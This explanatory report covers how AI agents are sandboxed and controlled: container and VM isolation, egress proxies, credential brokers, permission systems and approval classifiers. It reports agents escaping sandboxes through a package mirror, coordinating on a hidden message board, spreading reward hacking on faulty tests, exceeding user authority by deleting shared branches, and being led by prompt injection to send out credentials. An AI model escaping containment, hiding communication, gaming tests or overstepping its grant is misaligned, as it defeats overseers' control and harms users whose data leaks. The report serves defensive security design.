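Anthropic's chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary gVisor container on the company's servers and keeps the container's files for one session only. Users don't need to judge whether commands are safe, because nothing runs on their machines. The container protects Anthropic's infrastructure and isolates customers from one another. It also limits what Claude can do, since Claude has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's own files.

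Claude Code runs on the programmer's machine because it needs their files and tools. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing one, running a command or using the network. Anthropic considered this workable because the typical user can read commands and already installs software from untrusted sources several times a week. But users paid less attention to the requests as they saw more of them, so Anthropic added a process sandbox, which also reduced the number of requests. The sandbox uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The agent can now change files in the project folder without asking, and any network traffic goes through a program outside the sandbox that checks each destination.

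Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's desktop. Many of its users couldn't tell whether a command that searches a folder and deletes certain files is safe, so asking them to approve it would add little protection. Anthropic instead put the agent in a full VM, using Apple's virtualisation software on Macs and Microsoft's on Windows. On the host, the VM could access only the folder the user had selected and Claude's settings folder.

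Matching isolation to the user's expertise makes sense for mistakes that an expert would notice, but it helps less against deliberate attacks. In Anthropic's exercise with the malicious prompt, a researcher used an ordinary-looking email to trick an Anthropic employee into running the prompt. An attack on the kernel might not produce an approval request for an expert to refuse. Programmers' machines also often hold valuable credentials, which is a reason to isolate the agent more strongly than the programmers' expertise alone would suggest.

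### Running the agent loop inside or outside

In Cowork's first version, the harness ran the agent loop inside the VM, and no program outside the VM could grant an exception. Claude Code has a program outside its sandbox that decides whether to enforce it for each command. A persuasive injected prompt or a careless click can therefore lead Claude Code to run a command without that protection.

Under Cowork's stricter design, the product became unusable whenever the VM failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent loop onto the host and left code execution in the VM, so Claude can still reply and help find the fault when the VM fails. It also moved local MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other tools and data, out of the VM. They had been hard to audit there, and some needed to work with databases on the host.

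Anthropic says the move had minimal security impact because the VM still restricts the code that Claude runs. But Claude now also reads and writes files in connected folders from the host, where the application's own permission system restricts it, according to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*. A fault in that permission system could expose other files that the user's account can open, because no hypervisor would block access to them, whereas a fault in the old file tools could have affected only the folders mounted in the VM.

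Other operators also have to choose whether to run the agent's loop inside or outside the boundary. If the loop runs inside, its file tools and connectors are contained too, but code that the agent runs may be able to tamper with the harness, including its checks and logs. Running the loop outside protects the harness, but each tool that runs alongside the loop then needs its own restrictions.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent's loop and tools in one VM and a supervisor in another. The supervisor enforces the rules, checks the agent's requests and keeps the logs. Special processor features isolate the two VMs from each other and from the host, so an agent that took over its entire VM would still not control the rules. The agent's VM has one channel for files and one for network traffic, and both lead to the supervisor.

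Airlock's designers tested a prototype on a development board. It slowed file operations and small network messages by less than 15%, but cut network bandwidth by half or more. Airlock doesn't determine whether a permitted action is harmful, and it leaves some hidden channels open. For a high-risk agent, it is still better than keeping the supervisor in the agent's own VM, where the agent could disable it.

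### Mounting files

An agent usually needs some of the user's files. A mount makes a folder on the host appear inside the sandbox, and the operator chooses what the agent can do with it. In Cowork, a mount can be read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion.

Read-only access would suit the contract archive in the purchasing example. The agent could still read any password that someone had left in the folder, so Anthropic suggests copying only the files the agent needs. Read-write access lets an agent edit and create files. Blocking deletion doesn't stop the agent from replacing a file's contents with nonsense, so the operator still needs backups.

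An overlay lets operators review an agent's changes before they reach the original files. The agent appears to edit those files directly, but the system stores its changes in a separate layer, which a person can then apply or discard. Temporary files can go in a folder held only in memory, which disappears when the container stops.

Write access can also let an agent get around the sandbox. Some files, such as start-up scripts and the agent's own settings, contain instructions that other programs run automatically. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* warns that an attacker who can change these files may get code to run outside the sandbox later. Anthropic's sandbox package blocks changes to many such files by default. On Linux, however, it determines which files to block when it starts, so it misses files in projects that the agent creates afterwards. Anthropic advises that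 after an unattended run, users review everything the agent could write to.

A link inside a permitted folder can point to a file elsewhere on the host, so the software should work out where the link leads before checking whether the agent may access that file.

### Isolating agents from each other

Operators often run several agents at once, and protecting the host does not necessarily protect the agents from one another. If they run in containers on the same machine, an agent that exploits the shared kernel may reach the others. Separate VMs reduce that risk, but agents can also influence each other through shared files and messages, even when every sandbox works as intended. In the July incident, for example, thousands of OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a secret message board, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

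In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents learn to cheat from each other. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to report any problem they couldn't complete as specified. Agents that cheated wrote code to give the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

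In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. Among the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first problem, when the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent cheated to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after three rounds.

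Vaid did not randomly assign agents to have a cheating neighbour, apart from those next to the planted cheater, so the gap between 44% and 2% may partly reflect other differences, such as how tempting it was to cheat on each problem. Smaller experiments that controlled what each agent saw give stronger evidence of causation. With GPT-4.1, for example, adding one cheat marked "accepted" to a shared record raised the rate of cheating from 9% to 86%.

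The effect varied by model and task. Vaid used only GPT-5.6 Luna in the networks, and none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem. In a smaller experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. All the tasks were programming problems, so the rates may be quite different for agents that handle invoices or investigate intrusions.

Checking agents' work may not be enough if other agents can still see the rejected work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. An operator could keep work out of the shared record until it passes a check, though Vaid has not tested whether removing rejected cheats stops cheating from spreading.

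Starting a fresh agent for each task may also help. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

Agents in a team need to build on one another's work, so operators can restrict what passes between them rather than separate them completely. Anthropic suggests having one agent read untrusted material and send the main agent structured facts instead of the raw text, but warns that the main agent may trust those facts too much because they came from a fellow agent. Wang and Zheng's sandbox can divide a task into stages, so that one stage reads private data without network access, and another has network access but receives only what the first passes on. A compromised first stage could still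 pass on something harmful.

### Standard and custom components

Anthropic reports that standard components held up across its three products, but the software it built around them had flaws. It had good reason to trust hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp, which skilled attackers had been testing since long before AI agents existed. Its most consequential incident involved its own network proxy, which let data out through a permitted route. People outside the company also reported that Claude Code acted on some project settings before the user agreed to trust the project.

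Anthropic is describing its own products, and its account can include only the failures that somebody noticed. There is little to compare it with. Willison (2026) praised the account but complained that sandbox products rarely have thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

NVIDIA's experience supports part of Anthropic's finding. Over six months, the company's red team, which attacks systems to test them, assessed agents ranging from coding tools to always-on assistants. In the agents it could exploit, the recurring weaknesses were missing access controls, tools that could run any code, unrestricted outgoing traffic and exposed passwords. These are mostly faults in how people set up an agent, not flaws in a kernel or hypervisor. The container tests suggest something similar, since models escaped most reliably where the configuration was poor. OpenAI describes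 the sandboxes in its July incident as isolated virtual computers, but according to GitLab (2026), the way out was a flaw in a package proxy that the sandboxes had permission to use.

There is also evidence that standard components can fail. The VM that GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped from used widely deployed software. Abdollahi and colleagues cite known flaws in gVisor's network code and an October 2026 OpenAI report that several agents escaped from different sandboxes during training. They conclude that existing forms of isolation are insufficient.

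The more skilled an agent is at hacking, the less an operator can probably rely on standard components. An agent with modest skills is much more likely to get through a badly configured proxy than to find a new flaw in a hypervisor. A model that can search for flaws for hours without help may manage both, so a component's long record against human attackers is less reassuring. Most operators should still use standard components and mainly check the parts they have built or configured themselves. A security team that runs a model with reduced refusals should also plan for the VM to fail. It can remove devices the agent doesn't need, install updates quickly and keep valuable data and other systems off the host.

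## Limiting network access and keeping credentials out of reach

Even a sandbox that works perfectly can leak data, because most agents need a network connection and can send whatever they can read to any destination the network allows. Operators therefore restrict which destinations agents can reach and keep passwords and keys where agents can't read them.

### Default-deny rules and the proxy

Many networks let a program contact any website unless a rule forbids it. A default-deny network instead drops all outgoing traffic except to destinations on an allowlist. An operator can't foresee every address an attacker might use, but can usually list the few that a task requires. For the purchasing agent, these might be the model's vendor, the mail server, the contract archive and the payment system.

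*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes such a design for Kubernetes, software that manages large numbers of containers. The agent can reach only a name-lookup service, the model and a gateway. The gateway connects to separate tool servers, which hold the credentials and make any changes. The sandboxes that run the agent's code usually have no outside access. The access rules list domain names, such as github.com, because numerical addresses change too often to list.

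A proxy, a program that relays traffic, often enforces the allowlist. In Claude Code, the proxy runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic explains that it first compares each requested domain with the allowlist. If the domain is listed, the proxy looks up its numerical address and refuses connections that would lead only to the user's own machine or certain other local addresses. The user can approve an unlisted domain, or an administrator can have the proxy refuse all requests for unlisted domains.

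By default, this proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can detect that a program is contacting github.com, but not whether the program is downloading a library or uploading the company's source code. It also relies on the domain name the program gives, so code in the sandbox may be able to disguise its real destination. Docker warns of both problems in its own network filter for agents.

A proxy that decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again can apply finer rules. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* (2026) checks the site, the path within the site and the type of request, so an operator could allow only downloads from one folder. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a simpler option for Codex that permits only request types meant for reading. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the address in a read request can still carry a little data.

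Decryption also exposes every password and document to the proxy, which makes the proxy a valuable target. Some programs reject the proxy's certificate and stop working. In *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, McKerchar warns that decryption can be expensive and that network controls can fail in ways that are hard to diagnose.

None of these rules affect traffic that bypasses the proxy. Claude Code's allowlist doesn't cover its web-fetching tool or its local connectors. GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing code, says the firewall for its Copilot agent doesn't cover connectors or set-up steps. Some limits have to be built into the tools, because a rule that lets an agent reach a mail server doesn't control whom it emails. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends restricting which accounts a messaging tool can contact, but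 found that only some agents had even basic network filtering.

### What an allowed domain permits

In a February 2026 exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into running a malicious prompt. Anthropic later reported that Claude had sent credentials out in 24 of 25 runs. The request seemed to come from the user, so defences that look for departures from the user's wishes had nothing to detect. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same.

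All 25 runs used the same prompt, so the 96% success rate is not an estimate of how often such tricks work. It is still far higher than the 0.1% success rate for single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark. A model that is good at ignoring strangers' instructions can still carry out a harmful request from its own user. Either an egress rule that blocked the destination or a file rule that kept the credentials out of Claude's reach would have prevented the loss.

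An egress rule can't stop an agent from sending data to an attacker through a domain on the allowlist. Someone outside Anthropic reported a flaw of this kind in Claude Cowork. Cowork needs Anthropic's API to function, so the allowlist included the API's domain, but the API also accepts file uploads to any customer's account. A malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to an attacker's account, and the proxy would let them through.

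Anthropic now suggests treating each allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because an agent that can reach a domain can potentially use every function available there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations. Under the newer view, even a routine list grants a great deal. OpenAI's preset for installing software packages contains about 70 domains, including github.com, gitlab.com and google.com, and anyone can open an account and store files on several of these sites.

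Anthropic fixed the flaw by adding a proxy inside Cowork's VM that decrypts traffic to the company's API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the token issued for that session, so a request with an attacker's key fails even though the domain is still on the list. The check has to happen in the VM because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's, but code that took over the VM might be able to tamper with the proxy. The fix also covers only one domain, so any other allowed service that accepts uploads to strangers' accounts needs its own check.

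Another option is to limit which functions of an allowed service the agent can use. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for testing coding agents in which a relay outside the agent's environment handles all requests to the model's vendor. By default, the relay forwards only requests for the model's output, so the agent can't use the vendor's file storage or web search. For other sites, the system uses an ordinary list of allowed domains, and the paper acknowledges that an agent could misuse a site on that list.

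### Keeping secrets out of the sandbox

Programmers often put passwords and keys in a program's environment, a set of values the program can read while it runs. NVIDIA considers this reasonable if only the operator's own code runs there, but an agent that can run commands can read the same values. Storing credentials in files is no safer. An audit of the fleet of healthcare agents in *Caging the Agents* found 12 API keys in a start-up file. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read credential files anywhere on the machine, so users have to list the ones they want to protect.

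A broker lets an agent use a credential without holding it. The sandbox contains only a stand-in string, which the agent's code puts in its request. The broker checks that the request is going to an approved service, replaces the stand-in with the real credential and forwards the request. The agent receives only the reply. Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)* describes such a broker for the company's Hermes agent. Someone who took over the sandbox would get stand-ins that work only through the proxy.

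Operators should tie each secret to particular destinations. Claude Code can create new stand-in credentials for every session, but unless the user specifies where a credential may go, the proxy will add the real one to requests for any domain on the allowlist. The broker should also check replies for credentials, because some services send back the one they received.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports a test of one such system, Corvic Security Vault. The agent's code specified a service by name and completed an authenticated call to it without holding a reusable credential. Unrelated sites received no credentials. The researchers tested one configuration, in their own account, and least privilege and human approval are among the problems the paper leaves unsolved.

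Those problems remain because an agent can misuse a key without stealing it. If the purchasing agent can send any request through a broker, it can still make a bad payment. McKerchar recommends going further for the three to five most sensitive services. The agent would choose from a fixed set of tools and fill in their parameters, while separate software wrote and sent the request. The agent could pay an approved supplier but couldn't change the address of the payment service or call an unlisted function. But somebody has to define every tool in advance, and the agent can't improvise.

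### Tokens for one session

Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain, the operating system's store for passwords. The VM receives a token with reduced rights that is valid for one session. An administrator can cut off the agent by revoking this token, without affecting the user's own account.

Suppose a thief steals a credential from the purchasing agent and the owner notices a week later. The credential might be a key that gives access to three services for a year, or a token that gives access to one service for 15 minutes.

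| | Year-long key | 15-minute token |
|---|---|---|
| Services it opens | Mailbox, contract archive and payment system | Contract archive |
| Average time left, if stolen at a random moment | About six months | 7.5 minutes |
| Chance that it still works a week later | 98% | None |
| Effect of cancelling it | Every program that uses the key loses access | One session loses access |

The token's lifetime is about 35,000 times shorter, but the risk doesn't fall by the same factor. A program that sends ten requests a second can make 9,000 in 15 minutes, which may be enough to copy the whole archive. During that time, only the token's restriction to one service protects the payment system. A thief who controls the agent may also keep receiving new tokens until someone ends the session.

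A system can also bind a token to one agent so that a copy is useless to anyone else. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a broker of about 160 lines of code that issues such tokens and makes them short-lived. An agent that delegates work cannot pass on more rights than it has. The broker blocked all four kinds of attack in the paper's test, including token theft and attempts to gain extra rights, all of which succeeded against the default set-up. The test used the designers' own scenarios, so it shows that the mechanism works but not that it would withstand a determined attacker.

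### Four recurring faults in deployed agents

In July 2026, NVIDIA published advice on the four faults that its red team kept finding, whatever harness the agents used.

| Fault | What the team found | NVIDIA's advice |
|---|---|---|
| No control over who uses the agent | Agents held individual users' credentials but were open to any authorised user of the internal network | Admit only named users, and match the agent's rights to those of the person using it |
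| Tools that run any code | Anyone who could influence the model might be able to run commands | Avoid general command tools; otherwise permit only listed commands, in isolation |
| Unrestricted outgoing traffic | Attackers could send data out and connect directly to the agent's environment | Deny by default, and enforce the rules where the agent can't change them |
| Readable secrets | Tokens were in files, command histories and the environment | Use a secrets manager and short-lived tokens, and revoke each token after its task |

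NVIDIA doesn't report how many agents it tested or how often each fault occurred, so operators can use its list to decide what to check first, but not to estimate how common these faults are.

Tight egress rules forced the team to do everything through the agent itself, which made its attacks slower and less reliable. But the rules didn't protect secrets that the agent could read, because the team persuaded agents to reveal them in the chat. An operator can't block the chat without making the agent useless to its users, so secrets have to be kept where the agent can't read them.

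### What tight rules cost

McKerchar regards maintaining allowlists across many agents as a real burden. Coding agents often have to install packages, and nobody can predict which websites an agent will need when it investigates suppliers or malware. Each new connector may also need another entry on the allowlist.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how restrictions affected 12 coding agents. Each agent attempted 89 tasks three times under each set of rules. Under the strictest set, which combined a network allowlist with mostly read-only files and no administrator rights, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the rules prohibited.

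Network limits may account for only a small part of the drop in success rates. An intermediate test removed administrator rights but left the network and files open. GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, solved 71.9% of tasks with no restrictions, 56.6% without administrator rights and 53.9% under all the restrictions. Grok 4.5, in its own harness, solved 82.0%, 73.0% and 74.9% under the same three conditions, while its cost for a full set of tasks rose from about $46 to $82 and then to $123. The last step changed network, file and privilege rules together, so the network's share of the added cost is unknown.

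The agents in this experiment were not warned about the rules and encountered each limit as an ordinary software failure, so some of the disruption may be avoidable. The *Avalon-M1* proxy returns the reason for every refusal, so that a program fails immediately instead of waiting. GitHub's firewall reports the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it, which helps a person decide whether to allow the site. Operators can also begin by logging what a rule would block without enforcing it, as *Avalon-M1* and McKerchar suggest. The rule provides no protection during that period, so this approach suits low-risk work.

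An operator can also vary access by stage. Codex has full internet access while set-up scripts run, but by default loses it before the agent starts work. The agent gets its packages without keeping an open connection, although a malicious package could still do harm during set-up. In *Avalon-M1*, the system closes all connections from the earlier stage before the agent's first command.

Search tools are harder to restrict because many vendors run them on their own servers. Houlamy and colleagues point out that this traffic leaves from the vendor, so it never passes through the operator's proxy. Their system turns such tools off by default. An operator that wants search has to rely on the vendor's controls or provide a search tool through its own proxy.

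### Indirect routes through shared services

Many operators keep copies of approved packages on an internal server called a mirror. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a network that directs package requests to internal mirrors and logs the traffic from each sandbox. Agents can install software without contacting public sites, but many sandboxes then share the mirrors.

In the research environment involved in the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach a package mirror that could reach the internet. Checking only for direct connections between the sandboxes and the internet would have missed this route. OpenAI calls such indirect routes "transitive paths".

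The mirror also undermined the separation between agents. OpenAI had given them a shared credential for it, and in May agents began using this credential to build their message board, without needing to exploit a flaw.

Early in July, after agents had compromised the mirror, OpenAI withdrew the shared credential from new work and blocked the vulnerable functions. It resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. From the next day, agents escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw in the same service. OpenAI eventually removed the mirror from that environment. It now blocks direct and indirect internet access for high-risk work, apart from a cached service for specific tasks, and enforces these limits at two independent layers.

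An operator can look for similar routes by listing everything a sandbox can reach, then everything each of those services can reach, and so on. Any chain that ends at the internet is a possible way out, and any store that two agents can read and write is a possible channel between them. The list should include cloud services and private links to other networks, since OpenAI names both as possible indirect paths.

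A map like this records what the rules are supposed to do, so operators also need to test the rules from inside the sandbox. Before each run, Davidovich and colleagues had software check that every restriction was active, and the run did not start if a check failed. Claude Code is less strict by default. If its sandbox can't start, it runs commands without one unless the user or an administrator has changed that setting.

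*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) includes a control from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that requires organisations to test, at regular intervals they choose, whether data can get out. A test might try to send a harmless marked file through each permitted service to an account outside the company. Such a test would catch the kind of flaw found in Cowork, which a check of blocked domains would miss.

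The results of one round of tests soon go out of date. OpenAI warns that unrelated changes, made days or weeks apart, can combine to open a gap. It is adding automated probes that repeatedly test its controls and developing tools that use its own models to search for routes its staff haven't thought of. Those testing agents also need containment, since their task is to find a way out.

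## Granting permissions and approving actions

An egress rule can let an agent reach a company's login system, but the agent's permissions determine which accounts it may disable there. If the permissions don't settle whether an action may go ahead, a person or another program has to approve it before the harness carries it out.

### How a permission decision is made

Suppose a security team runs an agent that helps respond to intrusions, and the agent proposes to disable an employee's account. The software that checks this request needs to identify both the agent and the team it works for. It also needs the action, the exact account and the context, such as which incident the agent is investigating, what it has read and what it has already done. The software compares all this with its rules, then allows the request, refuses it or passes it to someone with the authority to decide.

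*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, November 2026), a research survey, distinguishes a grant from an approval. A grant gives an agent part of a user's authority under stated conditions. In an approval, a person explicitly confirms a sensitive action or a wider grant. Permission at one step doesn't carry over to the next, so an agent allowed to read an incident report may need separate permission to send it to an outside analysis service.

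The survey covers work on writing rules, assigning them to agents, checking actions and controlling where data goes. A system can combine all of these, but designers still have to choose what a permission depends on, which can be the agent's role, its current task, a particular object or the origin of the data behind a request.

### Roles, tasks, objects and data

Many companies grant permissions by role. An "incident responder" role might allow reading every log and disabling any account. Roles are easy to administer, but they have to cover every incident the team may face. An agent given this role to investigate one stolen laptop could therefore disable the finance director's account.

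*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) ties rights to the task instead. Before seeing any outside content, a language model reads the user's request and lists the tool calls the task requires, including the permitted values for each. Ordinary code then blocks any call that isn't on the list. If the task needs something else, the model can propose a new list. Another program checks whether the new list would permit any call that the old one didn't. If so, the change needs approval. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically.

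In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first, the agent is only allowed to search for that email. The list includes summarising recent emails and posting the summary to Slack, so the agent needs wider rights, which someone approves. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if this instruction misleads the model that writes the rules, the model can't add the right to send email unless someone approves it.

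Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks with prompt injections planted in the data. Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent still completed about as many tasks. The results with Progent come from a deliberately bad case in which the system approved every expansion automatically. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few to read.

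Hardy proposed object capabilities as the remedy for the confused deputy. With them, the agent would hold a capability to disable one particular account and could not disable any other. *AgentCap* (2026) describes a system that checks for a suitable capability before it forwards each tool call. But an agent often discovers which account is compromised only during the investigation, so something has to issue new capabilities as the work proceeds. If an attacker can influence which capabilities are issued, they offer little protection.

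Rules about the origin of data address this problem. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present a system called Fides that labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any part of it was, and only people who may read every part may read the result. For example, if A, B and C may read one file, and B, C and D may read another, the readers of a summary of both are:

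{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

Fides allows a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision to take it. For tools that send data out, Fides requires only that every recipient have permission to read the data. To keep untrusted text from affecting everything the agent does, Fides stores it in variables that the main model can pass to tools without reading. A second model, which has no tools, can extract a fact from the text in a fixed format.

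With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never when Costa and colleagues enforced their rules. Averaged over the four kinds of task, however, the ordinary agent completed 84% without the rules, while Fides completed only 50% with them. Many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules are meant to prevent.

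Later systems differ widely in how much they reduce task completion. *SPA* (2026) makes the agent plan before it reads untrusted data, and with this measure alone, attacks succeeded in 4 of 949 runs. Adding rules about where data came from stopped those four attacks but cut task completion from 53% to 29%. For most work, that loss outweighs the benefit, though all four attacks were on banking tasks. *PACE* (2026) combines capabilities with data origin and lowered task completion by at most 2.9 percentage points on the full benchmarks. In a smaller test, attackers who could adapt succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without *PACE* and in none with it.

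| Source | What rights depend on | Attack success, before and after | Task completion, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Task | 39.9%; 1.0% | About the same |
| Costa and colleagues | Data origin | 152 successes; none | 84%; 50% |
| *SPA* | Data origin, added to a fixed plan | 0.4%; 0% | 53%; 29% |
| *PACE* | Objects and data origin | 21 of 30; 0 of 30 | At most 2.9 points lower |

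The tests used different models and attacks, so the table can't be used to rank the systems. *PACE* was tested on only 30 attacks, too few to rule out an attack success rate as high as 11%. All 30 targeted something outside the agent's authority, and an attack that misuses a permission the agent needs for its task is harder to stop.

A single gap in the rules can undo much of the protection. *APPA* (2026) tested a rival set of rules that didn't check what passed from the agent's stored memory to the user. With the same model, the agent completed all 150 ordinary memory tasks under the rival rules and 71 under *APPA*'s, but 103 of 150 attacks through memory also succeeded under the rival rules.

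### Choosing the least access

Under the principle of least privilege, a task may have several minimal sets of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes a task in Microsoft's services for which either of two permissions is enough. Each allows something the other doesn't, and Microsoft rates both at the same privilege level. A program told to pick the smaller one would have no basis for choosing, so the operator has to decide which kind of access would be worse to lose control of.

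The rights a task needs also depend on how the agent does it. An agent could analyse suspicious files on the company's own machines or upload them to an outside service. Every right in the second plan may be essential to that plan, even though the task doesn't require sending files to anyone. Zhou and Zhang therefore suggest that the agent first look for an adequate plan π whose required permissions, A(π), all fall within its existing grant, G:

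A(π) ⊆ G

If the agent finds no plan that works within its current permissions, it can ask for wider permissions or offer a more limited result. It may need to look at some data before it can compare plans, so the operator could first authorise a limited search and then decide on further access.

### When permissions go stale

ASD and its partners list checking permissions only at start-up as a design flaw in agents. A permission that was right when the agent started can be wrong an hour later because the user has withdrawn it, another agent has used up a shared spending limit, or the tool itself has changed. Anthropic points out that a team can pin the version of a tool it installs locally, but a remote tool's behaviour can change at any time after someone approves the tool.

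The agent's token may still be valid in all these cases, and it may have been too broad from the start. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this permission correctly but issues a token that permits sending email in general. The mail service checks the token correctly and would let the agent send any document to anyone.

The harness should check each action against the current grant and the full details of the request just before the action takes effect. Even then, withdrawing a grant can't recall a sent email, and a request that another service has already accepted may still go through. If a request times out, the agent may not know whether it succeeded, so the harness should check with the service before it lets the agent try again or releases any money it had set aside.

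### Allowed actions that cause harm together

Checking each action separately misses harm that comes from their combined effect. In another example from the survey, a user authorises one purchase, and the agent delegates it to two others, each with permission to buy one item. Both stay within their limits, but the user gets two items instead of one. To prevent this, the system has to reserve the purchase for one agent in an indivisible step, so that the other can no longer buy anything.

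Some permissions are dangerous in combination. Willison warns against giving one system access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, because an instruction hidden in the content can make the system send the data to an attacker. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes Meta's Rule of Two guideline, under which an agent may have two of these properties without human approval but not all three. An incident-response agent has to read both private data and untrusted content, so it shouldn't be able to send data outside the company unless a person approves.

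Separate stages of an automated process can also cause harm in combination. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) reports that a researcher found two automated decisions that were each reasonable alone but together exposed secrets.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that records an agent's actions and blocks listed combinations of them. The test inserted the attacker's tool calls directly, as if the attacker already controlled the model, and 18 of 609 attacks got through. Four of them got through because nobody had listed the combination. Long lists are hard to avoid because an agent with 40 tools has 780 possible pairs and 9,880 possible groups of three. Denying the agent one of the three properties Willison names is easier than foreseeing every harmful sequence.

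The other 14 attacks used the same type of action as the legitimate task, so a rule about action types couldn't distinguish the attacks from the task. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written company policies into automatic checks, had a similar problem. AgentDojo's scoring recorded no malicious banking action that got past the checks, but injected instructions still diverted payments to payees the company already knew, because the policy allowed those payments. Tighter rules, such as matching each payment to an invoice, would help, but some decisions will still need judgement.

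### Approval fatigue

Usually, a person judges each risky action and approves or rejects it. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most commands are harmless.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, the vendor replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than ordinary users because they weren't working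 on their own systems, but that doesn't easily explain why the refusal rate fell over a session.

Users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 about half of the active command-line users had written rules to approve some commands automatically. Most of those rules were broad enough to let almost any code run.

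Asking for approval less often should help. When Anthropic put Claude Code in a process sandbox, permission prompts fell by 84%. Someone who used to see 100 prompts a day would see 16 and could spend about six times as long on each.

Rules about the origin of data can also reduce approvals. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) measured this on AgentDojo in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*. An ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed an average of 48.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed. When it asked only about actions that broke the rules, it needed 32.4, and Fides needed 18.8. All three used OpenAI's o3-mini. Fides looks better by this measure than its task-completion figures suggest, because those come from tests without human help. Prudentia, the researchers' own agent, also uses the rules when it plans. With a different model,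 it needed 19.2 approvals to Fides's 36.8 and completed almost as many tasks.

Prudentia can ask a user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each action based on it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user reads and endorses it once, and the agent does all ten without interrupting again. However, any instruction the user overlooks in the email then counts as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues note that their rules can't catch a model that misunderstands the task, so a company may still want a person to check important actions even when there is no sign of an attack.

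The contents of an approval prompt also affect whether approval is useful. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) reports that prompts give little protection when they omit an action's target or rely on facts an attacker has forged. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of individual requests. The gap suggests that people engage more with a plan than with a stream of commands, though some may simply prefer a different plan.

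### Automatic approval

Another program can review actions in place of the user, as in the system that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes. The agent can read files and edit those in the project folder without review. Most other actions go to a classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve a dangerous action, or the results of tool calls, which might contain a prompt injection.

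A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and a slower step then reasons about it. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent learns why and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

The classifier that approves actions blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised. In one type of case, an agent asked to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code) tries to delete branches from the shared server. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user.

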